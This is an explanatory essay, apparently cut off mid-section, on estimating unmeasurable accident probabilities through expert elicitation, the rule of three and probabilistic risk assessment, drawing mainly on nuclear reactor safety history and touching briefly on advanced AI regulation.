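# Using expert probability estimates in risk management when the probability cannot be measured

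## When a probability cannot be measured

Risk management means deciding how much danger to accept from an activity and how much to spend on reducing it. Governments do this for nuclear reactors, airliners and banks, and they are starting to do it for advanced AI. They can estimate the risk of common accidents from past records. A road authority, for example, knows roughly how many people will die on its roads next year because it knows how many died in each of the last ten years. The worst accidents, such as reactor meltdowns, are too rare to estimate this way, so regulators often ask specialists for a number. The careful way to do this is expert elicitation, a structured, documented procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from people who know the field. How far to trust such a number depends a good deal on why nobody could measure the probability.

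### From a countable risk to an uncountable one

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses a medical example. Radiologists have given a standard contrast agent to patients for many years, and about 15 in every 10,000 have had a serious reaction. Because there are many patients, one patient's reaction has no effect on another's, and the drug has not changed, we can tell without an expert that the next patient's chance of a reaction is about 0.15%.

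An observed frequency is less reliable when the event is rare. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports 8 accidents with serious core damage at commercial power reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one in 1,900 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Three of the eight accidents happened at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, after the same tsunami. Counting them as one accident gives a frequency of about one in 2,500.

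Next, suppose the event has never happened. A hospital gives a new contrast agent to 167 patients and sees no reaction. The observed frequency is zero, but nobody believes that the risk is zero. The record can only set an upper limit on the probability, and that limit is higher than most people expect.

When a system keeps changing, another problem is that its accident record may describe machines that no longer exist. Raju's average combines the reactors of 1969 with those of 2012. Visualizing Energy, in *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, gives estimates from the early 2000s of one core-damage accident in 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years, a rate at least ten times lower than Raju's average. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, used near-accidents to get more data, mainly from older Western plants. It also found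 major improvement since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and a recent frequency close to those calculated estimates. Raju allowed for up to a fifty-fold improvement over time and still found the record incompatible with manufacturers' calculated figures for new designs, which are below one in a million. Both findings can be true, because the estimates for existing plants are at least twenty times higher than the manufacturers' figures. But the fifty-fold limit is Raju's assumption, and accident counts alone cannot show whether it is right.

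People may also cause the event on purpose. A saboteur, unlike a corroded valve, looks for the weakest point in a plant's defences. If guards protect one entrance well, attackers move to another, and the past frequency of attacks is no longer a reliable guide to future ones. For this reason, some security specialists refuse to put probabilities on intentional acts at all.

Finally, experts may not agree on the model, meaning how causes lead to harm. Engineers may dispute how often a large earthquake will strike a reactor, but they mostly agree on what happens to fuel that loses its cooling water. Economists have no comparable agreement about how a fall in house prices becomes a banking crisis, and researchers who study advanced AI disagree about whether some routes to catastrophe exist.

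| | Reactor meltdown | Airliner failure | Banking crisis | Catastrophe from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Yes | Yes | Yes in any one country | Yes |
| Never happened | No | Often true of a new model | No | Yes |
| System keeps changing | Slowly | Mostly between models | Yes, with new products and rules | Yes, within months |
| People may cause it on purpose | Through sabotage | Through sabotage or hijacking | Seldom, though fraud contributes | Through misuse |
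| Disagreement about the model | Limited | Limited, worst for software | Wide | Very wide |

### What the number means when there is nothing to count

A frequency is a fact about repeated trials, while a subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) connects the two with a lottery basket of well-mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A blindfolded person is about to draw one coupon, and the paper defines "probability 0.632" as the confidence that person should have of drawing 632 or lower. An engineer who gives the same number for a pipe break is reporting the same degree of confidence, even though the break will happen once or not at all.

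Sixty years earlier, the economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He kept the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar instances, either by calculation (dice) or from statistics (house fires). He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to belong to such a group, such as a manufacturer's decision about whether to enlarge a factory.

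It is tempting to take Knight as an authority for refusing to put numbers on unique events, but Knight did not go that far. The manufacturer, Knight insisted, does form a judgment of probability, and also a judgment of how far to trust it. The difference between the factory and the house fire is one of degree. Knight even held that for a person facing one isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. That may be true of a manufacturer, who can act on a hunch. A regulator has to defend the number to people who do not share the hunch. (Safety engineers never took up Knight's vocabulary. They say "risk" whether or not anyone can measure the probability.)

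Knight's book also uses an urn to separate chance from ignorance. One man knows only that the urn holds red and black balls. Another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The first would have to bet at even odds, the second at three to one. Neither knows which ball will come out next, and counting the balls would not tell them, because the draw is a matter of chance. The first man is also ignorant of the proportion of red balls, which he could learn by counting. Kaplan and Garrick make the same distinction for power plants. They imagine running a plant for millions of years to see how often its turbine trips, or suddenly shuts down, and then assign subjective probabilities to the possible frequencies. The method also works for meltdowns. An analyst might be 90% confident, for example, that the frequency is below one in 10,000 reactor-years.

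*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely ignorance. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Developers also build these systems by using an automatic procedure to fit billions of internal values to data, rather than by assembling parts they understand. They therefore have no blueprint from which to predict what the systems will do.

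Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. People may be able to list possible futures but not say which is more likely, in which case they cannot calculate expected losses. Some analysts then use imprecise probability, which replaces the single number with a range.

Kaplan and Garrick held that probability is needed most when data are scarce, and that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities. The second claim is hard to sustain. Winkler and colleagues applied a family of "noninformative" starting assumptions, which statisticians choose so as to favour no particular answer, to the same evidence of ten trials without an event. Depending on the assumption, the upper limit on the event's probability, at 95% confidence, ranged from almost zero to 0.238.

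### Risk as a list of scenarios

Their definition of risk has lasted better. For Kaplan and Garrick a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Each scenario becomes a triplet of a description *s*, a probability *p* and an amount of damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk in this way, by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

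Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. One accident might have a one-in-ten chance each year of killing ten people, and another a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million. The formula gives one expected death a year for both, but no government would treat them alike. They preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting curve gives, for every level of damage, the chance of at least that much.

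The list's obvious weakness is that it contains only scenarios somebody thought of. Critics had already raised this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 assessment of reactor accidents. Kaplan and Garrick answered that the alternatives to reactors also have unlisted scenarios, which is fair. They also proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. That fact is weak evidence, because analysts name each surprise and list it separately once it happens, so the "other" category stays empty however often surprises occur. Analysts also can't know how much damage to enter for a scenario nobody has imagined.

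### The rule of three

If analysts named a scenario in advance and it has never occurred, that record is evidence, and a short formula measures how strong it is. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications.

Suppose that each of *n* trials has the same probability *p* of producing the event, and that the trials are independent. One trial passes without the event with probability 1 − p, and all *n* do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

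(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and Eypasch and colleagues advise using it when *n* is above 30.

For 1,000 reactor-years without core damage, the bound is 3/1,000, or one accident in about 333 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's power reactors, which number about 440 according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, would have more than one core-damage accident a year. They accumulate 1,000 reactor-years in a little over two years, so a period that long without core damage anywhere rules out almost no accident rate that anyone believed.

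Stricter targets need far longer records. Raju reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year, to be below one in 10,000. Supporting that from operating records alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident. The world's civil nuclear reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and some had accidents. The manufacturer Westinghouse calculated a rate of about five accidents in ten million reactor-years for its AP1000 reactor, which would take about six million accident-free reactor-years to support.

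Aviation has the same difficulty with software. Engineers would have to test a flight computer's program for 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine, to show that it fails less than once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of software that lives depend on.

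People misread the bound in several ways. It is a ceiling, not a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate. For 1,000 reactor-years that is one in 2,500, seven and a half times lower than the ceiling. The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and the probability is constant, so it does not cover a new design, or one flood that reaches four reactors on the same site. It also does not measure how bad the accident would be.

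The "95%" means that if the true probability were higher than 3/n, a record with no events would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true probability is below 3/n. Calculating that chance requires a prior, which describes what one believed before seeing the data. When no events have been recorded, the result depends mostly on the prior. For the 167 patients on the new contrast agent, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues started instead from the old agent's rate of 0.15%, gave it only as much weight as data from 28 patients, and got an estimate of 0.022%. If they had given it as much weight as data from 5,000 patients, the estimate would have been about 0.145%. Even if the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would have been a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

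Using the ceiling to be on the safe side can backfire too, because a higher false-alarm rate for a test lowers the estimated chance that a positive result is correct. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The estimated chance that she had the disorder was below 2% with a false-alarm rate of 3/n, but about 5% with the rate that Winkler and colleagues thought most reasonable.

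### The official's choice

An official deciding whether to license a reactor of a new design cannot measure its accident rate, because it has never operated. The official could ask experts to estimate the probability of an accident and compare their estimate with a limit. Experts can use evidence that an accident count leaves out, such as the physics of the core, test results for pumps and valves, and near misses at similar plants. They can combine this evidence using fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures lead to a large one. The official's decision then depends on which experts were consulted and what they already believed.

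Another option is a deterministic requirement, a safety rule that the plant must meet whatever the estimated probability. For example, the rule might require the plant to survive the failure of any single component. No one has to defend a probability to enforce it. But someone had to decide which failures the rule should cover, and they probably could not have done so without some idea of what was likely.

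The remaining option is to combine fixed requirements with probabilities. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five do this. They want the same for advanced AI but expect the fixed requirements to be the harder part, because engineers can guarantee little about a system whose workings they cannot explain.

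## Breaking a rare accident into parts that can be estimated

A reactor that has never run has no record of meltdowns to count, but pumps fail to start, valves stick and power lines go down often enough for engineers to keep records. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts estimate the frequency of an accident by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. To do this, they draw event trees, which trace a fault forward to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which trace a system failure back to its causes.

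### Drawing the trees

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling water once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. It has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails once in 100 demands. To draw the event tree, the analyst writes the loss of cooling water at the left of the page, then adds a fork for whether pump A starts and, if it doesn't, another for whether pump B starts. Multiplying the frequency of the initial loss by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path.

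| Path | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Pump A fails, pump B works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both fail and the core overheats | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The frequencies add up to 0.1 because every loss of cooling water must end in one of these ways. The estimated frequency of core damage is once in 100,000 years. A full assessment has thousands of paths, which begin with events such as burst pipes, fires and earthquakes. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage gives the plant's core damage frequency.

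If engineers have tested a pump thousands of times, they can calculate its failure rate from the records. Otherwise they draw a fault tree. They write "pump A delivers no water" at the top and list the possible causes underneath. The motor might fail (probability 0.005), a technician might have left a valve shut after maintenance (0.004), or the electricity supply might fail (0.001). Any one of these is enough, so the engineers join them with an "OR" gate and add the probabilities, which gives 0.01. Adding slightly overstates the total, because two of the causes can occur together. If several things must all go wrong, the engineers use an "AND" gate and multiply. Each cause can have causes of its own, so they extend the tree downward until they reach parts with usable records.

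### One cause, two failures

Multiplying the two pump failures assumed that they were independent. Now suppose that both pumps run on the same electricity supply. Each still fails once in 100 demands, but 10% of those failures, the ones due to the supply, hit both pumps at once. The remaining 0.009 is each pump's own. The chance that both fail is

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

and multiplying by 0.1 gives about 0.000108 a year, or once in roughly 9,000 years. That is eleven times as often as before. The shared supply causes only a tenth of each pump's failures, yet it accounts for more than nine in ten of the cases where both pumps fail.

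In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safety devices at once, so their failures are not independent. Adding more of the same device does little to reduce this risk. A third identical pump would make core damage a hundred times rarer if the pumps failed independently, but because they share a supply, it only reduces the frequency from about once in 9,000 years to once in 10,000.

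An analyst can spot a shared power supply on a drawing, but it is harder to spot a manufacturing defect that two pumps share or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute from around 1970 about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when the plant needed it. The reactor manufacturer General Electric claimed the odds were less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's safety advisers, thought the system would fail about once in 1,000 demands, because an electrical fire or a shared defect could disable all the redundant parts together. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Other experts gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

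Raju makes the same point with the 13 backup diesel generators at Fukushima. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 of them would be about one in 100 billion, but the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 in one afternoon.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme. Nuclear officials adopted them partly for political reasons. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had published a study of the damage a severe reactor accident could do, and people remembered its figure of 3,400 deaths. Officials insisted that such an accident was extremely unlikely but had no good way to show it. Wellock describes two estimates of the probability from the 1960s, neither of which the agency published. One was a major accident in every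 500 years of reactor operation, and the other was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. About sixty people worked on the project, which took three years and cost about $4 million. Its stated purpose was to estimate the danger to the public realistically and compare it with other dangers people already lived with. One senior official privately hoped it would bury the 1957 study.

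In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. This surprised the people who had commissioned the work, because they were used to hearing one in a million. Engineers had designed plants to survive the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the team found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk.

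The executive summary was more reassuring. According to its comparisons, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. It gave the reactor probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which is remarkably narrow for a kind of accident that had not yet happened at an American commercial plant.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but not the way Rasmussen's team had used it. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that the uncertainty was much larger than the study stated. Lewis repeated the point on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that Rasmussen probably agreed.

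On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, and PRA seemed to have no future as a regulatory tool. The Commission also told its staff to send the critical review to everyone known to have received the study, according to a memorandum by its secretary (Chilk, 1979, *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*).

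Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks like this one and human error as important. *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, a short history on the NRC's website, says the commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered risk assessment important for licensing, inspections and the choice of research.

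Three Mile Island vindicated the team's list of dangers. It was much weaker evidence about their core-melt estimate of one in 20,000, since a single accident is compatible with a wide range of frequencies. Even Science Applications, Inc., a defender of the industry, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, though it also argued that the study had probably overstated the risk twelvefold. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) was more favorable to the study, concluding from the operating record that the core-melt figure could be too low by a factor of four at most.

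### Estimates against the record

The record is now much longer. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents, or one in about 1,900 reactor-years, which looks far worse than one in 20,000. But Raju mainly disputed the even lower figures that manufacturers gave for new designs. The least ambitious claim came from the French company Areva, which put the rate for its EPR reactor at about seven accidents in ten million reactor-years. Even after allowing for a fiftyfold improvement and counting Fukushima as one accident, Raju estimated the probability that the true rate was that low at about one in 100 billion.

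That number is less damaging than it looks, because Raju's limit allows at most a fiftyfold improvement, and an EPR would have to be about 700 times safer than the average past reactor to match Areva's figure. Still, a manufacturer who claims a 700-fold improvement should be able to show where it comes from.

Critics had made similar counts soon after Fukushima, and the NRC's staff replied to them. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, objected that a worldwide average treats all reactors as interchangeable. In fact their designs, sites and operating rules differ, and owners have changed the plants a good deal over the years, often because an accident or a PRA exposed a weakness. Estimates for 61 American reactors ran from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 reactor-years. The average was one in 20,000, the same as in 1975.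 (This is largely a coincidence, because the newer figures include fires and earthquakes and the old one did not.)

Siu and colleagues also showed that published estimates based on accident counts ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 500, depending on which reactors and accidents the author included. There is no official list of accidents to count. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) found four core melts at power reactors, while Raju found eight. Rose and Sweeting counted Fukushima as one melt rather than three, included a 1967 accident in Scotland that Raju left out, and omitted two in France and one in East Germany. Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima appear on both lists.

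One way to check whether the estimates are consistent with any of the accident lists is to suppose that every reactor had a core damage frequency of one in 20,000, and calculate how often chance alone would produce at least as many accidents as each list contains.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 700,000 |
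| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 145 |
| American reactors only, from Siu and colleagues | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 6 |

The top row overstates the mismatch because the calculation assumes that accidents are independent, and the three at Fukushima were not. The NRC is right that counting rules matter, but the worldwide record is hard to reconcile with one in 20,000 on any of these lists.

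The argument about differing designs is stronger. The American record fits the American estimates, since one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would not be surprising if the true frequency were one in 20,000. But it would fit many other estimates too. From that record alone, Siu and colleagues calculated a 90% range from one accident in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 1,250, so the true frequency could be fifteen times the PRA average and nobody could tell from the accidents. Treating every plant as different also makes estimates harder to check, because the more narrowly regulators define the group of comparable reactors, the fewer accidents there are that could prove an estimate wrong.

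Rose and Sweeting looked for later improvements in smaller incidents, which are common enough to show a trend. In the larger of their two data sets, the yearly chance of an incident or accident at a reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. The smaller set showed no clear improvement after the first few hundred reactor-years. The 60% fall is far smaller than a fiftyfold reduction, but it may understate the progress against meltdowns, because a plant can get better at stopping small faults from growing without having fewer of them.

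The estimates for individual parts have held up better than either side's totals. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates used in PRAs were generally consistent with later operating experience. The same was true of four of the five kinds of safety system that the NRC checked. Some early expert guesses about how often initiating faults would occur turned out to be too high. If the totals are wrong, the error is probably in how analysts combined the parts or in what they left out.

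### Why Japanese estimates are so low

Similar nuclear plants can have very different estimated core damage frequencies, which suggests that the estimates reflect more than how safe a plant is. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared eleven Japanese reactors with American ones of the same general type and generation. They looked only at accidents that begin inside a plant running at power, leaving out earthquakes, tsunamis and floods. The Japanese estimates ranged from one in 230,000 to one in 1.3 million reactor-years. The paper reports that they were on average about ten times lower than the American ones, though averaging the American reactors it lists gives a factor nearer seven. Some of these older Japanese plants had lower estimates than certain new American designs.

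The researchers found several partial explanations for the gap. Japanese analysts use lower failure rates for some important parts, including emergency diesel generators and pumps, and for some items the difference is close to tenfold. An additional safety facility that Japanese plants have installed since Fukushima roughly halves the estimate. Loss of electrical power contributes more to the risk in many American assessments, but the gap remains when this is excluded. Nobody has rerun the Japanese models with American data, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes. The researchers doubt that the plants themselves are ten times safer, and they worry that owners could use such low numbers to argue that no further improvement is needed.

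The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, similarly objected that American assessments assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

Disagreements like these do less harm when an analyst compares two versions of the same plant. Suppose the owner wants to keep a backup pump out of service for longer during repairs. The analyst runs the model with the old and new repair times and subtracts one result from the other. If the model underestimates the risk of fires, the error appears in both runs and much of it cancels. The NRC uses such differences in many of its decisions. It treats an increase of less than one in a million per reactor-year as very small, but considers other factors even then.

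### Accident paths that nobody drew

Better records of pump failures make the estimate of how likely a pump is to fail more precise, but they cannot reveal a path missing from the tree. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that they could not prove their list was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident important enough to change the overall risk.

The Reactor Safety Study contained little about fire. In March 1975, a few months before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of many safety systems, but the study included only a cursory analysis of it. Analysts later built detailed fire models and found that fires were a significant part of the risk at many plants. Most analysts had also concentrated on reactors running at full power until a French study, published in 1990, found that the core damage frequency during shutdown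 for refuelling could be comparable under some conditions, in which case an estimate that covered only full power left out about half the risk.

Leaving a path off the tree can only make the total too low, because every path adds to it. Cautious assumptions elsewhere may make up for this, but nobody can check whether they do. The published uncertainty ranges don't help much either. Siu and colleagues explain that these ranges usually reflect doubt about the inputs, such as failure rates, but not doubt about the model. They also exclude whole subjects, such as sabotage and the ageing of the plant. Even with these omissions, the top of the range was at least about ten times the bottom in most of the full assessments from the 1980s, including NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of five plants.

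### When the model itself is wrong

The tree may also include the right path and get it wrong, for example by assuming that a pump will work in conditions where it won't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote down what this possibility does to a very small probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

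P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A risk report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the report is right. Readers need P(X), which also depends on how likely the report is to be wrong and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader allows only one chance in 1,000 that it is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. The total would still be about one in a million if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

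The formula affects reactors very unevenly. Take Westinghouse's five accidents in ten million reactor-years for the AP1000. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and that in this case the AP1000 is no better than the average reactor of the past, with one accident in about 2,000 reactor-years:

(0.99 × 0.0000005) + (0.01 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.0000055

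The result is about one in 180,000, eleven times Westinghouse's figure. Applying the same 1% doubt to an ordinary American plant, estimated at one in 20,000, raises that estimate by only 9%. Both plants would still meet the NRC's goal of less than one in 10,000, so the doubt would not change a decision based on that goal. But it would undermine any claim that the AP1000 is a hundred times safer than the older plant.

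Ord and colleagues collected indirect evidence of how often careful arguments are flawed. One analysis suggested that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were slips in rounding or copying. These findings don't directly measure the error rate of risk assessments, but they make one in a billion look absurdly low as the chance that an expert has made a serious mistake.

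An argument can go wrong in its theory, in the model built on that theory, or in the calculation. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics well enough, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Longer arguments have more places for mistakes. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, used about 30 steps to put the chance of a certain disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the upper limit it gave for the annual risk.

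One objection is that a mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower. This is reasonable when the estimate is 30%, but not when it is one in a billion, because the true risk can then be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can be completely sure that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has any reason to think dropping the pencil is more dangerous than holding on to it, so the two imaginary risks cancel.

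The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of the accident if the safety argument is unsound. A flawed argument for safety doesn't make the thing dangerous. Five years after the Brookhaven collider started up, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety, and when they repaired it the estimated risk was still tiny. For reactors, the accident record gives a rough idea of how high the risk might be if the model is wrong. For a kind of accident that has never happened, there is no such record, so experts have to judge this probability too. The formula also treats an argument as either sound or unsound, which suits a proof in physics better than a PRA, since a PRA always contains some errors and may still be good enough.

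Ord and colleagues recommend getting a second argument that does not rely on the first. If each argument has a one-in-100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. As in the calculation for the two pumps, the weak point is the assumption of independence. Two teams of analysts who use the same failure data, and who learned from the same textbooks which accidents to look for, can easily make the same mistake.

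## Obtaining a probability from an expert

Analysts who draw fault trees eventually need probabilities that they can't get from maintenance records. For example, no one has deliberately melted a full-size reactor core to measure the pressure at which the surrounding building fails, so someone has to judge. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a formal method for questioning experts when it reassessed reactor risk in the 1980s, partly in response to the Lewis review, according to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*. The NRC published the resulting study of five plants in 1990 as *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150). Later guidance borrowed most of the method's steps.

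### Who could know the answer

Some questions have no experts. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, warned in his talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014) that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict anything about it. Morgan is most doubtful about questions whose answers depend on how individuals and societies behave. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a chapter on evidence for decision makers, defines experts more broadly, as anyone sufficiently familiar with the subject.

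Most of the NRC's questions pass Morgan's test. The NRC reserved its panels for 28 issues that mattered to the total risk, were very uncertain and had no widely accepted data. Most were about physics, such as how much hydrogen a melting core produces or how large a leak a failed pump seal causes. One was about what plant staff might improvise during a long accident, which is much closer to the kind of question Morgan distrusts.

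The Commission set up seven panels of three to ten people from the nuclear industry, universities, its own staff and its contractors. It wanted a mixture because people with similar training tend to make similar assumptions. A panel also needs members from minority schools of thought, even small ones, because, as Morgan points out, an elicitation is not an opinion poll.

The people who know most about a device often work for the company that makes it. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) describes how the NRC handled one such case. An employee of a pump manufacturer had information the panel lacked about how a pump behaved under severe stress. The employee testified to the panel but did not join it, so the members heard the evidence and decided for themselves how far to trust it.

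### A question that someone could settle

Decision analysts test whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the future but cannot read the organisers' minds, and asking whether this person could answer without more information. "How strong is the containment building?" fails this test. "At what internal pressure will the building start to leak?" is better, but the clairvoyant would still need to know how hot the building is and how small a leak counts. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* describes an elicitation about two flame retardants. Afterwards, the experts said that misread questions might have affected their answers and that they had wanted a box for "out of my expertise".

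Experts should be asked to estimate a quantity that people could measure, at least in principle. A computer model of groundwater might use one number for the spacing of cracks in rock, although real cracks vary in size and direction. Winkler, Hora and Baca advise asking experts how easily water passes through the rock instead, and calculating the model's number from the answer.

Organisers also split large questions into smaller ones. Whether a melting core bursts the containment building depends on how high the pressure rises and how much pressure the building can withstand. The NRC gave these two questions to separate panels, so the specialists in molten fuel did not have to estimate the strength of steel and concrete.

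The way a failure is split into component events affects its estimated probability. In a European exercise, eight teams estimated how often one reactor's backup water system would fail. The highest estimate was 25 times the lowest, and the ratio rose to 36 after the teams compared their reasoning. When they all used one fault tree, the ratio fell to 9. When they also used the same failure data, it fell almost to 1, but any mistakes in the tree or the data would then affect every team's estimate.

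Finally, the expert has to give the probability as a number, because people mean different probabilities by the same words. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an example from the analyst Sherman Kent. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Leading members of the US Environmental Protection Agency's science advisory board disagreed far more about the word "likely". Morgan reports that the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000, and that some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely".

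Official definitions don't fully solve this. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared how people understand such phrases with the definitions used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much narrower and more extreme than the ones people had in mind.

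### Training against overconfidence

A metallurgist may work on reactor steel for thirty years without ever stating a belief as a probability. In training, such experts practice stating probabilities and, most importantly, learn that the ranges they give will probably be too narrow.

This error can be large. Organisers usually ask for quantiles, which are values that the expert thinks the truth has a stated probability of falling below. Alpert and Raiffa asked business students for the 1% and 99% quantiles of quantities from an almanac. The truth should have fallen outside that range 2% of the time, but it did so 46% of the time. A second group gave ranges that should have missed the truth 0.2% of the time but missed it 40% of the time. Students asked for "astonishingly" high and low values still missed it 38% of the time. The students seem to have had the same idea of a wide range whatever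 the instructions. In groups that saw their results after ten questions, the misses fell from 34% to 19%, which is a clear improvement but still far too many.

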